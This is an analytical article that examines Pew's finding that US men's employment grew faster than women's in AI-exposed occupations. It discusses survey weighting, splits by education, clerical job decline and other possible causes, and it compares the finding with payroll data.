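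Losing one month of 42 makes little difference to an average, but the seasonal imbalance between the two periods has a bigger effect. The earlier period covers three full years, while the later one includes January to June four times and July to December only three times. The basic CPS files are not seasonally adjusted, so an occupation that is busiest in the first half of the year will seem to have grown.

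Employment in a seasonal occupation, such as tax preparation, could appear to grow because the two periods include different mixes of months. If an occupation employed 120,000 people from January to June and 80,000 from July to December every year, it would average 100,000 in the earlier period and about 103,400 in the later one, an apparent growth of 3.4%. Few occupations are so seasonal, and the effect cancels out of the comparison between men and women if both follow the same pattern. Pew could have removed the effect by giving each calendar month equal weight.

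### Changes to the population estimates

The most awkward break comes from the survey's weights. The Census Bureau estimates the country's population separately, because a sample of households can't measure it, and sets the CPS weights to match by age, sex, race and Hispanic ethnicity. It updates these estimates each January, but the BLS doesn't revise earlier months. Some of the resulting jumps are large. The Roosevelt Institute's *The Other Big Jobs Revision That Matters This Year* put the January 2025 jump at 3.05 million people.

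When applied to December 2025 data, the new weights from the January 2026 update lowered the estimate of employed men by 1.588 million, or 1.8%, and raised the estimate of employed women by 155,000, or 0.2%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Adjustments to Household Survey Population Estimates in January 2026* (2026). The main reason was new demographic detail from the 2020 census, which pointed to fewer men aged 25 to 54 and more women aged 65 and over than the Bureau had assumed.

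Six of Pew's 41 later months use the new weights, which lowers men's measured growth by about 0.3 percentage points. The change therefore biases the estimates slightly against Pew's finding that men gained more jobs than women. The Census Bureau issued a corrected file for January 2026 on 11 March, well before the last of Pew's data came out (*CPS Dataset Revision Archive Footnotes*, 2026).

The other 35 months are a bigger problem because the update corrects errors that go back as far as April 2020, so the CPS probably counted too many employed men throughout 2023–25. If the December 2025 correction applied equally to all those months, average employment for 2023–25 would be about 1.6% lower for men and about 0.2% higher for women.

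A correction of the same percentage in every occupation would lower the men's line but leave its growth per point at 6.3%. At the software developers' score, men's growth would fall from about 15% to about 13%. The crossing point would move from 0.83 to about 1.13, roughly the score of home health aides. Women would be ahead across a third of the scale instead of a quarter.

The real correction would vary by occupation. The new weights lowered the estimated number of employed White people by 3.8% and raised the number of employed Asian people by 7.1%. Asian Americans hold a large share of software jobs, so the old weights may have understated employment near the top of the exposure scale, and correcting them could make the lines steeper. The 2017–19 figures also have a weakness, because they are based on the 2010 census. If they also included too many men, part of the error would cancel out.

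It is unclear whether Pew made any adjustment, and the government provides no simple way to make one. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Experimental series accounting for January 2026 population control effects* corrects the total labor force and employment figures back to April 2020, but not the figures for men and women separately or for occupations. The BLS also advises against combining those series with official estimates from before April 2020, and Pew's entire baseline falls before that date.

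## How the result differs by education

Nearly all of the gap between men and women comes from workers without a bachelor's degree. Pew estimated growth per point separately for three education groups. In two of them, men's employment growth rose with AI exposure while women's fell. The table shows the estimates, which Adkins charted for Axios, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' 2025 count of employed people aged 25 and over in each group. The gap is the men's figure minus the women's, in percentage points.

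| Education | Men, growth per point | Women, growth per point | Gap | Employed men (millions) | Employed women (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school or less | +8.8% | −9.5% | 18.3 | 26.5 | 16.9 |
| Some college | +3.6% | −6.0% | 9.6 | 18.1 | 16.9 |
| Bachelor's degree or more | +0.8% | +0.7% | 0.1 | 31.9 | 33.3 |
| All workers | +6.3% | +0.2% | 6.1 | 76.5 | 67.1 |

The gap between men and women among workers with a high school diploma or less is three times the overall gap. It is about half as wide among people with some college and almost disappears among those with a bachelor's degree. The "some college" group includes both people who left college without a qualification and people with associate degrees, which usually take two years. Of the 16.9 million employed women in this group, 8.2 million have an associate degree.

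These differences grow as exposure rises. If the education lines compound as the overall ones seem to, a two-point increase in exposure goes with an 18% higher ratio of later to earlier employment for men with a high school diploma or less (1.088² ≈ 1.18) and an 18% lower ratio for women with the same education (0.905² ≈ 0.82).

A figure of −9.5% per point compares employment growth in occupations whose exposure scores are a point apart. It doesn't mean that 9.5% of women with a high school diploma or less lost their jobs, or even that fewer of them were working. Suppose their employment grew by 15% in an occupation that scores 1. The line would then show growth of about 4% at a score of 2 and a fall of about 6% at a score of 3. News coverage gives the slope for each education group but not where the lines start, so the score at which growth turns into decline is unclear. Either rapid hiring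 in care jobs with low exposure or job losses in offices could make the women's line slope downwards.

For workers with a bachelor's degree, neither estimate is statistically significant. Sampling noise alone could produce slopes that small even if growth were unrelated to exposure. The true slopes may still differ from zero, and graduate men and women may not have fared equally well. If the margin of error is wide, an estimated gap of 0.1 points could be consistent with a real gap of several points, and the margin is unknown. But a gap close to 18 points would probably have shown up to some degree in groups of more than 30 million people each.

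It is also unclear whether Pew included workers under 25. About 10.1 million men and 9.8 million women aged 16 to 24 had jobs in 2025, and most people of that age have not finished a bachelor's degree. A student who works at a reception desk moves from the "some college" group to the top group on graduating, so some of the movement between groups comes from people finishing their studies.

### Why the overall figures are not averages of the groups

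Pew's overall slopes, 6.3% for men and 0.2% for women, are well above the averages of the slopes for the three education groups. Weighted by the head counts in the table, those averages are about 4.2% for men and −3.6% for women.

The overall figure for women, 0.2%, can't be an average of the figures for the education groups (−9.5%, −6% and 0.7%) weighted by their shares of employment. Graduates would have to make up more than nine-tenths of employed women, and they make up about half. The way Pew weights occupations may explain some of the discrepancy. Another reason is that the number of workers with degrees has grown, and these workers are concentrated in exposed occupations.

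In a hypothetical economy, employment in every occupation grows by 10% among degree holders and shrinks by 5% among everyone else. Two of the occupations start with 100 workers each.

| Occupation | Degree holders | Other workers | All workers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low exposure | 10 → 11 | 90 → 85.5 | 100 → 96.5 | −3.5% |
| High exposure | 80 → 88 | 20 → 19 | 100 → 107 | +7.0% |

Employment grows by 10% among degree holders and falls by 5% among other workers, regardless of AI exposure. Total employment growth is still 10.5 percentage points higher in the exposed occupation, only because more of its workers have degrees. Someone who looked only at the totals might conclude that AI exposure helps employment.

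A 2023 Pew Research Center report found that half of workers without a high school diploma, and a third of those with only a diploma, held jobs in its least exposed category, compared with 7% of workers with at least a bachelor's degree. That report used an older and broader measure of exposure, but the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* also found that college graduates are more likely than the workforce as a whole to work in AI-exposed occupations.

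The share of workers with a bachelor's degree has also risen, and faster among women. In annual figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Higher share of employed women than men held a bachelor's degree* (2026), the share of employed women aged 25 and over with at least a bachelor's degree rose from an average of 44.0% in 2017–19 to 49.0% in 2023–25. The share for men rose from 38.4% to 41.5%.

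Those shares allow a rough estimate of how much rising education could matter. If the total number of employed women had stayed the same, the number with degrees would have grown by about 11% and the number without would have fallen by about 9%. The equivalent figures for men are 8% and 5%. Putting these rates into the two occupations above gives the following results:

- Women's employment falls by 7% in the low-exposure occupation and grows by 7% in the high-exposure one, a difference of 14 points.
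- Men's employment falls by 4% and grows by 5%, a difference of 9 points.

The sizes are only illustrative, because few pairs of occupations differ as much in education as these two, but the direction is more informative. Rising education would raise the slopes of both of Pew's overall lines, the women's more than the men's. This probably accounts for some of men's 6.3% per point, and it may be why women's overall figure is slightly positive although two of their three groups have steep negative slopes. On this reasoning, rising education hides part of the gap between men and women rather than creating it.

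The example assumes that degree holders' employment grows at the same rate in every occupation, and the result changes if it doesn't. Suppose instead that graduates replace five of every 100 workers in each occupation, perhaps because employers ask for degrees more often. In the low-exposure occupation, the number of workers without degrees falls from 90 to 85, or 6%. In the high-exposure one, it falls from 20 to 15, or 25%. Employment of workers without degrees would then fall more sharply in more exposed occupations, even though total employment in each stayed the same.

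This kind of replacement could explain some of the negative slopes for women without degrees. It can't be the whole explanation, because it should also produce a negative slope for men without degrees, and their slope is positive. Degree holders should have a strongly negative slope too, since adding five degree holders to 10 is a 50% increase, while adding five to 80 is only a 6% increase. But Pew's estimates for degree holders are close to flat.

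### The jobs behind the split

In 2025, 44.6 million employed men and 33.8 million employed women aged 25 and over had no bachelor's degree. Many of the men drive trucks, build things or move freight, which are jobs with low AI exposure. Women with the same education more often work as secretaries, receptionists and customer service representatives, which are more exposed. *Men see stronger job growth than women in AI-exposed occupations, Pew finds* reported that the gains for men without degrees in highly exposed occupations therefore involve a relatively small share of those men.

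The most recent CPS counts show how many people work in these fields, but not how many of them have degrees. In the third quarter of 2026, 12.2 million people worked in transportation and material moving, 8.1 million in construction and extraction, and 16.2 million in office and administrative support, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed people by sex, occupation, class of worker, full- or part-time status*. Office support had 304,000 fewer workers than a year earlier and construction had 664,000 fewer, while transportation had 445,000 more. These changes are poor evidence of a trend because the new population weights of January 2026 affect all three. In 2023, 24.3% of employed women worked in sales and office occupations, compared with 14.0% of employed men, according to an earlier Bureau table.

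*How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) gives head counts for individual occupations, based on a 2024 federal survey of employers: 2.5 million general office clerks, 1.7 million secretaries and administrative assistants outside legal, medical and executive offices, 965,000 receptionists and information clerks, and 831,000 medical secretaries. Federal job projections imply that customer service representatives are a larger group, at roughly 2.8 million.

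Few men work in some of these jobs. The Institute for Women's Policy Research (IWPR, 2026) reported that women make up over 91% of full-time secretaries and administrative assistants. If the same share holds for part-timers, the 1.7 million secretaries include about 150,000 men. Even if none of those men had a degree, they would be about 0.3% of all employed men without one.

Comparing men and women in the same occupation is less reliable for workers without four-year degrees. An earlier Pew Research Center analysis found that young men and women with four-year degrees often work in the same professions, but that there is much less overlap among those without degrees. There are plenty of male and female accountants with degrees to compare, but few male secretaries or female carpenters without degrees, which makes those comparisons noisier. Pew's largest gaps are in the groups where this comparison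 is hardest to make.

Men and women with the same job title may also do different work. Among the 20 largest occupations for women, IWPR found the widest pay gap among secretaries and administrative assistants, where women working full time earned 72.4% as much as men, compared with 96.9% among receptionists. The secretaries' gap could come from unequal pay for the same work, or from men and women holding different kinds of secretarial jobs or working for different kinds of employers.

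Among workers without degrees, AI exposure affects a larger share of women than men because the two groups hold different jobs. That difference in jobs doesn't explain why men's employment grew faster than women's within the same exposed occupation.

### Who could move to other work

If AI did eliminate clerical jobs, the harm to workers would depend on what they could do next. Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, a study for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. The study draws on a more technical paper by Manning and Aguirre, who work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. CBS News covered this research in its report on women's jobs.

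The study gives each of 356 occupations, which together cover 95.9% of the US workforce, a score for adaptive capacity. This means how well its workers could get through a change of job if they lost the one they had. The score combines four things:

- **Savings.** The measure is the median worker's wealth, leaving out homes, vehicles and businesses and subtracting unsecured debt. People with savings can afford to search for longer.
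- **Age.** A large share of workers aged 55 or over lowers the score. Among people who lost jobs in the Great Recession, those aged 55 to 64 were about 16 percentage points less likely to find work afterwards than those aged 35 to 44.
- **Location.** Occupations score higher if their workers tend to live in areas with many jobs per square mile.
- **Transferable skills.** Manning and Aguirre compare an occupation's skills and work activities in O\*NET with those of every other occupation. They then average the similarities, giving more weight to occupations that employ many people or that the government expects to grow.

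The growth weights can lower an office worker's score when the occupations that best match their skills are expected to shrink. Suppose a clerk's skills have a similarity of 0.9 with one occupation and 0.5 with another, and each employs a million people. The plain average is 0.7. If the first occupation is expected to shrink by 20% and the second to grow by 20%, the score becomes (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1.2) ÷ 2, or 0.66.

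Manning and Aguirre put the four measures on a common scale, average them with equal weight and convert the result to a percentile. The figure for secretaries and administrative assistants is 14%, meaning their occupation ranks above those of only 14% of US workers. The figure for marketing managers is 100%. Yet on one of Eloundou's three scores, the two occupations have almost the same AI exposure, 59% for secretaries and 60% for marketing managers.

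Across the whole workforce, exposure and adaptive capacity tend to rise together, with a correlation of 0.5. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-average capacity to adapt. Another 6.1 million, or 4.2% of the workforce studied, are in the bottom quarter for adaptive capacity. Using data from Lightcast, a labor market analytics firm, Manning and colleagues calculated that 86% of this group, or about 5.2 million, are women.

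Ten occupations in Manning and Aguirre's table meet both conditions, and together they employ the 6.1 million workers. General office clerks, secretaries and medical secretaries account for about 5 million of them. Insurance sales agents are the next largest group, with 469,000 workers. Receptionists score 30% for adaptive capacity, just above the 25% cut-off, although the Brookings study mentions them among the large occupations of concern. Customer service representatives aren't among the 15 highly exposed occupations with the lowest adaptive capacity. So the most vulnerable group overlaps only partly with the jobs Pew names for women without degrees.

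The total depends on where the cut-off is set. Office clerks, at 22%, are close to it, and moving that occupation across would remove 2.5 million people. Another version of the research, a chapter in the 2026 book *The Economics of Transformative AI*, covers 300 occupations instead of 356. In that version, Manning and Aguirre count only 3.3 million workers with high exposure and low adaptive capacity, or 2.5% of the workforce studied. In both versions, these workers are mainly in clerical and administrative jobs, which makes that finding more dependable than either total.

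Manning and Aguirre measure how hard it would be to recover from losing a job, not how many people have lost one or are likely to. They call occupations with high exposure and low adaptive capacity "vulnerable", and they state that predicting displacement is beyond the scope of their paper. Their results are compatible with few clerical jobs disappearing. Their score also doesn't include changes in men's and women's employment since 2017, so their results would be the same if Pew had found no gap.

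The study doesn't sort people by education either. Its 6.1 million people include clerks with bachelor's degrees, and every clerk gets the same score regardless of savings, age or town. The evidence behind the index comes mostly from local layoffs, after which people could look for similar work elsewhere. If AI reduced demand for many kinds of office work at once, the jobs most similar to a secretary's might also become scarcer, and the index could understate how hard it would be to find new work.

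*AI and Emerging Risks for Women Workers* (Goldman, Coan and Gallagher Robbins, 2026), an April 2026 brief for the advocacy group National Partnership for Women & Families, produced a similar number using a different count. It examined the occupations in which AI may particularly affect women. According to Wakerell-Cruz, in *Women set to lose more jobs to AI than men*, the brief found that women hold 83% of the jobs in the 15 occupations it identified as most exposed, compared with 47% of all jobs. About 6 million women work in those occupations.

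The two figures of around 6 million count different groups. The Brookings figure includes men and covers only exposed workers with low adaptive capacity, while the National Partnership's counts only women. The 83% depends on stopping at 15 occupations. Pew's scale places software developers and financial managers near the top, and a longer list that included many such jobs would probably have a lower share of women. Neither count supports the prediction in Wakerell-Cruz's headline, because both describe who holds exposed jobs today.

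## Possible causes of the gap

Pew's analysis doesn't identify a cause, and AI is one of several candidates. Pew compared men and women in the same occupation, so women's larger share of exposed jobs and the decline in office work can't explain the gap by themselves. An explanation has to show why men and women with the same job title fared differently, and why the difference grew with AI exposure. Ideally, it would also explain why there was almost no gap among graduates and why women did better than men in the least exposed occupations.

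A cause that only removes women's jobs would not explain men's gains. Among workers with a high school diploma or less, the gap is 18.3 percentage points per point of exposure, and the rise among men accounts for 8.8 of those points.

### Automation of women's tasks

An occupation has one exposure score, but people with the same job title can do different work. Suppose a company employs 100 male and 100 female office administrators. The women spend 40% of their time scheduling and typing up notes, while the men spend 20% of their time on those tasks and the rest on suppliers and equipment. If software does half of the scheduling and typing, and the company cuts staff in proportion, 20 women and 10 men would lose their jobs. On a building site, software can do little of anyone's work, so there would be almost no difference between men and women, and the gap would therefore widen with exposure.

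There is some reason to think that men and women do divide work this way. For example, the wide pay gap among full-time secretaries could mean that men and women with that title hold different kinds of jobs. But most research on AI and women's work compares one occupation with another. In *When AI Enters the Workplace, Who Faces Greater Risks?*, Cerquitelli (2026) found that female-dominated occupations are more exposed to language models. In those occupations, low-paid jobs are about as exposed as high-paid ones, while in male-dominated occupations exposure is concentrated in skilled, well-paid work. Cerquitelli concluded, partly from earlier research, that women in low-paid jobs may face more automation. This is a reason to worry about clerical workers, but differences between occupations can't explain why female clerks would fare worse than male clerks.

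Automation would also be expected to cause job losses, but Pew found strong job growth for men in the most exposed occupations. Automation could cause both losses and growth if cheaper office work increased demand for the tasks that men do, but that additional assumption needs its own evidence.

Data on individual workers' tasks would help test whether automation explains the gap. The survey by Bick and colleagues asks people which of their occupation's ten most important tasks are part of their own job, and researchers could split the answers by sex. If automation is the cause, the gap should be widest in occupations where women do more of the tasks that AI can perform, and there should be no gap where men and women do the same tasks, however high the exposure score.

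### Men's greater use of AI

AI could also help men more than it hurts women. If AI makes its users more productive, employers have a reason to keep them and hire more people like them. If men also use it more than women do, men's employment will grow faster. This wouldn't matter in occupations where AI is of little use to anyone.

Some of the best evidence on AI use within occupations comes from Europe. Henseke (2026), in *From Exposure to Adoption*, analysed interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 countries, mostly from the first half of 2024. Overall, 13.8% of men and 9.7% of women used generative AI at work. Henseke also compared men and women in the same occupation, adjusting for education, industry, computer use and type of tasks. Men and women were about equally likely to use AI in the least exposed fifth of occupations, but men were 7.5 percentage points more likely to use it in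 the most exposed fifth.

This pattern could explain Pew's result. However, Henseke uses only about 40 occupational groups, compared with Pew's 480, so some of the 7.5-point difference may come from men and women doing different jobs within a group. Danish research that Henseke cites largely avoids this problem. It found that women in 11 exposed occupations were 16 points less likely than men to have used generative AI for work, and that a gap remained between men and women in the same workplace with the same mix of tasks.

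More recent surveys suggest that women are catching up. In February 2026, 50% of US men and 47% of women said they used AI chatbots, according to Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026), which Anderson and Park (2026) republished in October. In 2024 the figures were 39% and 28%, but Pew changed the question between surveys, so the exact size of the change is uncertain. Daily use was still more common among men (27%) than women (20%). Among employed people, 40% of men and 35% of women used chatbots for tasks at work, but these figures combine all occupations and don't show the difference within any one occupation.

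Henseke also cites international data from late 2025 in which the adoption gap was much smaller, and suggests that women in Europe may have started using AI later. If a head start in adoption caused Pew's gap, men should have pulled ahead mainly in 2023 and 2024, and the gap should have grown more slowly as women caught up.

Women may use AI less for reasons that have little to do with their jobs. *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (Stephany and Duszynski, 2026), which surveyed about 9,200 UK adults in 2023 and 2024, found that men's lead in frequent personal use of AI was especially wide among people who worried about its effects on mental health and the environment. Even if women used AI as much as men, they might benefit less. *When AI Met Gender* (Seo and Chung) argues that women who use AI face a penalty because others judge them less competent for doing so.

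The main difficulty with attributing the gap to men's greater use of AI is its size. At the top of Pew's scale, men's employment grew by about 17 percentage points more than women's. If AI affects employment only by helping the people who use it, and men are 7.5 points more likely to be users, employment among users would have to grow by about 230 percentage points more than among non-users (0.075 × 230 ≈ 17). With the Danish gap in use of 16 points, the figure is still about 108, so the number of users would have to more than double relative to non-users for reasons other than people taking up AI. This calculation ignores the possibility that men use AI more intensively, but it is hard to see how adoption could account for more than a small part of the employment gap.

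Other evidence also suggests a small effect. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) summarises research which found that AI adoption was not the main driver of the fall in early-career employment in Denmark. Henseke found that AI users more often said technology had removed some of their tasks, but the association nearly disappeared when similar occupations were compared across countries. That evidence is from 2024, when the tools were weaker and fewer people used them.

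The education split also counts against the explanation that men gained more jobs because they use AI more. In Henseke's data, exposure raised AI use more among workers with higher education, so a male advantage from using AI should be most visible among graduates, but Pew found almost no gap among them. In the survey by Bick and colleagues, only 7.6% of US receptionists regularly used generative AI, so men's greater use could make little difference in that occupation.

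Jobs building AI don't fit the education split either, because they mostly go to people with degrees. Hiring for these jobs could raise men's employment in computing, since women made up 26% of US hires into AI occupations in 2025, according to LinkedIn research that Adkins cites.

A direct test would compare men and women in the same occupation who use AI equally. If men's employment still grew faster, differences in AI use would not explain the gap.

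### Older office technology

Clerical work was shrinking long before generative AI. The number of Americans working as secretaries and administrative assistants fell from about 3.5 million in 2004 to 2.1 million in 2024, according to *A grim job outlook meets a scrappy workforce* (Savage, 2026), an Associated Press report that draws on the CPS. Emily Rolen, an economist at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, told Savage that technologies which raise productivity had limited demand for office workers. Examples include word processing, scheduling tools and transcription software.

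The number of secretaries fell by 40%, an average of 2.5% a year. ChatGPT appeared more than 18 years into the period, so if the decline was steady, more than nine-tenths of it happened before then. The decline was probably uneven, and changes to the occupation codes make the totals less comparable. Still, a decline of 2.5% a year would have reduced the number of secretaries by about 15% between Pew's two periods, even without AI.

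A shrinking occupation creates a within-occupation gap in men's favor only if women's employment falls by a larger percentage than men's, as seems to have happened among secretaries. Women were nearly 97% of secretaries in 2004, and recently they were a little over 91% of those working full time. If that share also holds for part-timers, the number of women fell by about 44%, from 3.4 million to 1.9 million, while the number of men rose from roughly 110,000 to 190,000.

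That resembles Pew's result, and much of it may have happened before ChatGPT. Retirement could be part of the reason. Savage reports that 34% of secretaries are 55 or older, compared with 23% of all workers. If most retirees are women, and employers replace only some of them with a more mixed group of recruits, women's employment falls faster than men's even if no one favours men.

Secretarial work may be one case of a wider change, in which occupations that used to be almost entirely male or female are slowly mixing. Because Pew measures percentage growth, small movements of this kind can look large:

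- An office occupation has 90 women and 10 men. If two posts pass from women to men, men's employment grows by 20% and women's falls by 2%.
- A building trade has 95 men and 5 women. If one post passes from a man to a woman, women's employment grows by 20% and men's falls by 1%.

Among people without degrees, many exposed jobs are mostly female and many of the least exposed are mostly male. If each sex were moving into jobs dominated by the other, men would therefore see faster growth in the most exposed jobs and women in the least exposed. Graduate men and women more often share the same professions, so their gap would be small. Pew found all of these patterns. This explanation is speculative, but easy to test by adding each occupation's share of women in 2017–19 to the model. If such mixing is responsible, the gap should depend on that share, and the exposure score should add little.

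International data are evidence against a long-running male advantage in job growth across exposed occupations as a whole. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, found that women's employment grew faster than men's in highly exposed occupations between 2012 and 2022, as women entered traditionally male fields. This is compatible with mixing, since women gained jobs where they had been scarce. But if the same was true in the United States, the overall gap Pew found is a recent reversal and needs a more recent cause.

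Applying Pew's method to an earlier pair of periods could settle much of this. Comparing 2011–13 with 2017–19 would work well because the CPS used one set of occupation codes throughout those years. If men's lead in job gains already grew with AI exposure then, generative AI can't have started the pattern.

### The pandemic, remote work and fewer openings

When offices closed in 2020, some employers learned to manage without a person at the front desk and may never have refilled the post. If women held more of those posts than men with the same job title, women's employment would have fallen further than men's. The effect would be largest in office occupations, which tend to have high AI exposure scores. This explanation is plausible, but showing it would require records of which posts employers dropped and who held them.

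Researchers have studied remote work more, though mainly for its effects on young people. In *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined*, an analysis for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2026) found that unemployment among graduates under 29 rose from 3.1% in 2017–19 to 3.7% in 2022–25, while it fell slightly among older graduates. They estimate that remote work explains 64% of the rise, which came from occupations that can be done remotely. They argue that employers prefer experienced people because new staff are harder to train at a distance. The rise began before AI spread widely, and the difference between younger and older workers remained when the researchers held AI exposure constant.

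Pew's gap is among people without degrees, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported a similar pattern for them in the same research. But the published results aren't split by sex. Remote work could create Pew's gap only if women in an exposed occupation were less experienced than the men, or if employers were less willing to train women remotely. Remote work might even help women, since it can make an office job easier to combine with caring for children.

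Some of the jobs central to Pew's result are hard to do from home. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use a classification that puts bank tellers, file clerks and receptionists among the jobs with fairly high AI exposure and little scope for remote work. If the gap is as wide in those occupations as in equally exposed ones that people can do remotely, working from home isn't the main cause.

Remote work also makes it easier to hire abroad. Savage describes an executive assistant in El Salvador who works for a US company through a firm that places Latin American assistants. The CPS covers only people living in the United States, so a job that moves to El Salvador lowers the count just as a job replaced by software does.

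A general shortage of openings is another possible cause. The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* (2026) found that the share of 18- to 24-year-olds with a job fell by 2.2 percentage points between April 2023 and December 2025, and that the decline in job openings was the largest factor. Rising demand for workers with AI skills accounted for about 45% of the fall. The contributions can add up to more than 100% because other factors pushed employment up. The measure of AI demand is based on job advertisements that ask for AI skills, so it doesn't capture jobs lost to automation.

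The estimated effects were smaller for people entering the labor market with no more than a high school diploma. Fewer openings lowered their employment rate by an estimated 0.8 percentage points, and demand for AI skills lowered it by an estimated 0.3, but their actual employment rate rose by 0.8. The study didn't report results for men and women separately.

Fewer openings could still reduce women's employment more than men's within an occupation if women leave jobs more often. Suppose an office has 100 men and 100 women, and 10 men and 16 women leave in a year. If the employer replaces only half of each group, 95 men and 92 women remain. Women's employment has fallen by 8% and men's by 5%, without automation or any preference for men. For the gap to widen with exposure, hiring would also have to fall more in exposed occupations, or the difference in leaving rates would have to be greater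 there. Hiring and leaving rates by sex and occupation would show whether this is happening.

Women have taken most of the recent payroll jobs, so a general slump in women's employment does not explain the gap. Any disadvantage for women must have been specific to certain occupations.

A loss of part-time jobs may be one cause of the gap. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) groups occupations by how much their AI exposure has risen. In the quarter of occupations with the largest rise, part-time employment fell by about 4% while full-time employment grew by about 1%. In the quarter with the smallest rise, part-time employment grew by about 10%. Women are more likely than men to work part time, so a loss of part-time jobs would reduce women's employment more than men's, even within the same occupation. Repeating Pew's comparison for full-time workers alone would show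 how much this contributes to the gap.

### Employers' demand for degrees and women's gains in education

Some of the decline among women without degrees may reflect more women earning degrees. A receptionist who finishes a bachelor's degree and keeps her job leaves the non-degree group, and the share of workers with a degree has risen faster among women than among men. Because women without degrees often work in exposed office jobs, this shift could make the group's decline steeper.

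Women earning degrees can't easily explain the overall gap, because a receptionist who earns a degree still counts as a woman in her occupation. She drops out of that count only if she leaves, perhaps to become a nurse. For such moves to produce the overall gap, women would have to leave exposed occupations for better jobs more often than men do. The head counts would look the same whether women left for better jobs or were displaced by AI.

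Employers could also have become more likely to require a degree, but that alone should have hurt men without degrees too. It would explain the gap only if the new requirements applied mainly to jobs that women without degrees usually hold.

Higher requirements may be partly an effect of AI, as St. Louis Fed researchers suggest that demand for AI skills is raising them for entry-level jobs. If an employer replaces a clerk who has a high school diploma with a college graduate who can use AI tools, education and AI are both part of the cause.

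The CPS could help separate these possibilities because it interviews many of the same people a year apart. Researchers could take women without degrees in exposed occupations and count how many had a degree, a different occupation or no job a year later, then do the same for men. If displacement was widespread, more women should be out of work or in worse-paid jobs. The CPS doesn't follow people who move house, so the results would miss some of those who changed jobs.

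### The timing problem

These explanations are hard to separate because Pew compared only two periods. Its baseline ends in 2019 and its later period begins in 2023, so a change that was complete by 2022 looks the same as one that began with ChatGPT. The table gives three invented histories of women's employment in one occupation, in thousands.

| Year | Long-term decline | Pandemic loss | Decline after ChatGPT |
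|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 101.6 | 100 | 100 |
| 2018 | 100.0 | 100 | 100 |
| 2019 | 98.4 | 100 | 100 |
| 2020 | 96.8 | 92 | 100 |
| 2021 | 95.2 | 90 | 100 |
| 2022 | 93.6 | 90 | 100 |
| 2023 | 92.0 | 90 | 98 |
| 2024 | 90.4 | 90 | 92 |
| 2025 | 88.8 | 90 | 85 |
| January–June 2026 | 87.6 | 90 | 80 |

In every column, employment averages 100,000 in 2017–19 and 90,000 in the later period, so Pew's method would show a 10% fall in each. But the outlook differs, because employment is stable after the pandemic loss and falling by several thousand a year after ChatGPT.

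A year-by-year version of Pew's analysis would tell these histories apart. For each occupation and year, it would take the number of men per woman and measure how far this ratio had moved since 2019. It would then estimate how the movement varied with exposure:

ln(men ÷ women in year *t*) − ln(men ÷ women in 2019) = *a* + *b* × exposure score

The analysis would estimate *a* and *b* separately for every year. Here, *b* is roughly the extra growth in men's employment, relative to women's, for each point of exposure. Pew's overall figures imply an average *b* of about 0.06 for the later period compared with 2017–19. If older technology or gradual mixing is responsible, *b* should rise steadily from 2017 onwards. If a lasting pandemic effect is responsible, *b* should jump in 2020 or 2021 and then stay flat. If generative AI is responsible, *b* should stay near zero until the end of 2022 and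 then rise.

The choice of dates needs care. *Practice Makes Perfect* (2026), a study of how AI affects the returns to education and experience, uses years that run from November to October, so that no year mixes months before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The CPS also switched occupation codes in January 2020, just before the pandemic. An annual figure for 2020 would combine the effects of the new codes and the pandemic, but a jump already visible in January and February would suggest that the codes caused it.

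Single years contain fewer interviews than Pew's pooled periods, so the estimates would be noisier. Grouping occupations into a few bands of exposure would help reduce the noise.

Knowing when men's lead began to grow might not settle what caused it. If it began in 2023, AI could be the cause, but so could the fall in hiring that the St. Louis Fed traces from April of that year. If it began in early 2022, ChatGPT could not have started it. The earlier date is plausible because *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) found that the risk of unemployment in exposed occupations started rising then. Interest rates also began to rise in March 2022.

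No one seems to have published this test for men and women. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran a similar test by age, using monthly payroll data starting in 2018. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020. This relative employment was back near its 2018–19 level by November 2022, then fell by about another 17 points. The pandemic's effect on that comparison had therefore largely disappeared by the time ChatGPT was released, but the same may not be true of the gap between men and women. *Stanford and ADP have new payroll data on Gen Z women* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports growth rates by sex for this age group, which the team released in July 2026, but they start in late 2022, so they can't show whether a gap was already opening.

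## What other employment data show

The closest check on Pew's result comes from payroll records. In July 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab and ADP Research, the payroll company's research arm, added a breakdown by sex to their Canaries Dashboard, an online tracker of employment by age and AI exposure. The dashboard follows about 25,000 firms, which employed 4.6 million people in more than 730 occupations in November 2022. It ranks the occupations by one of Eloundou's exposure scores and divides them into five groups with equal numbers of occupations.

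Stanford's growth rates by sex are for workers aged 22 to 25, the age group whose employment varies most with exposure.

| Workers aged 22 to 25 | Women | Men | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most exposed fifth, per year since November 2022 | −4.5% | −2.5% | 2.0 |
| Least exposed fifth, per year since November 2022 | +1.3% | +2.7% | 1.4 |
| Most exposed fifth, past year only | −5.4% | −3.1% | 2.3 |
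| Least exposed fifth, past year only | −3.6% | +1.1% | 4.7 |

In the payroll data, young women did worse than young men in all five exposure groups, whereas Pew found women ahead in the least exposed occupations. The gap also widens much less with exposure than in Pew's analysis, from 1.4 points a year in the least exposed fifth to 2.0 in the most exposed.

Over the past year alone, the gap was wider in the least exposed fifth of occupations. That figure is weak evidence because the group is small. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of the sample, or about 340,000 people, and the least exposed fifth had 6.4% of all jobs. If the same share of young workers held those jobs, the group would be about 22,000 people, few enough that a handful of large employers could change the result.

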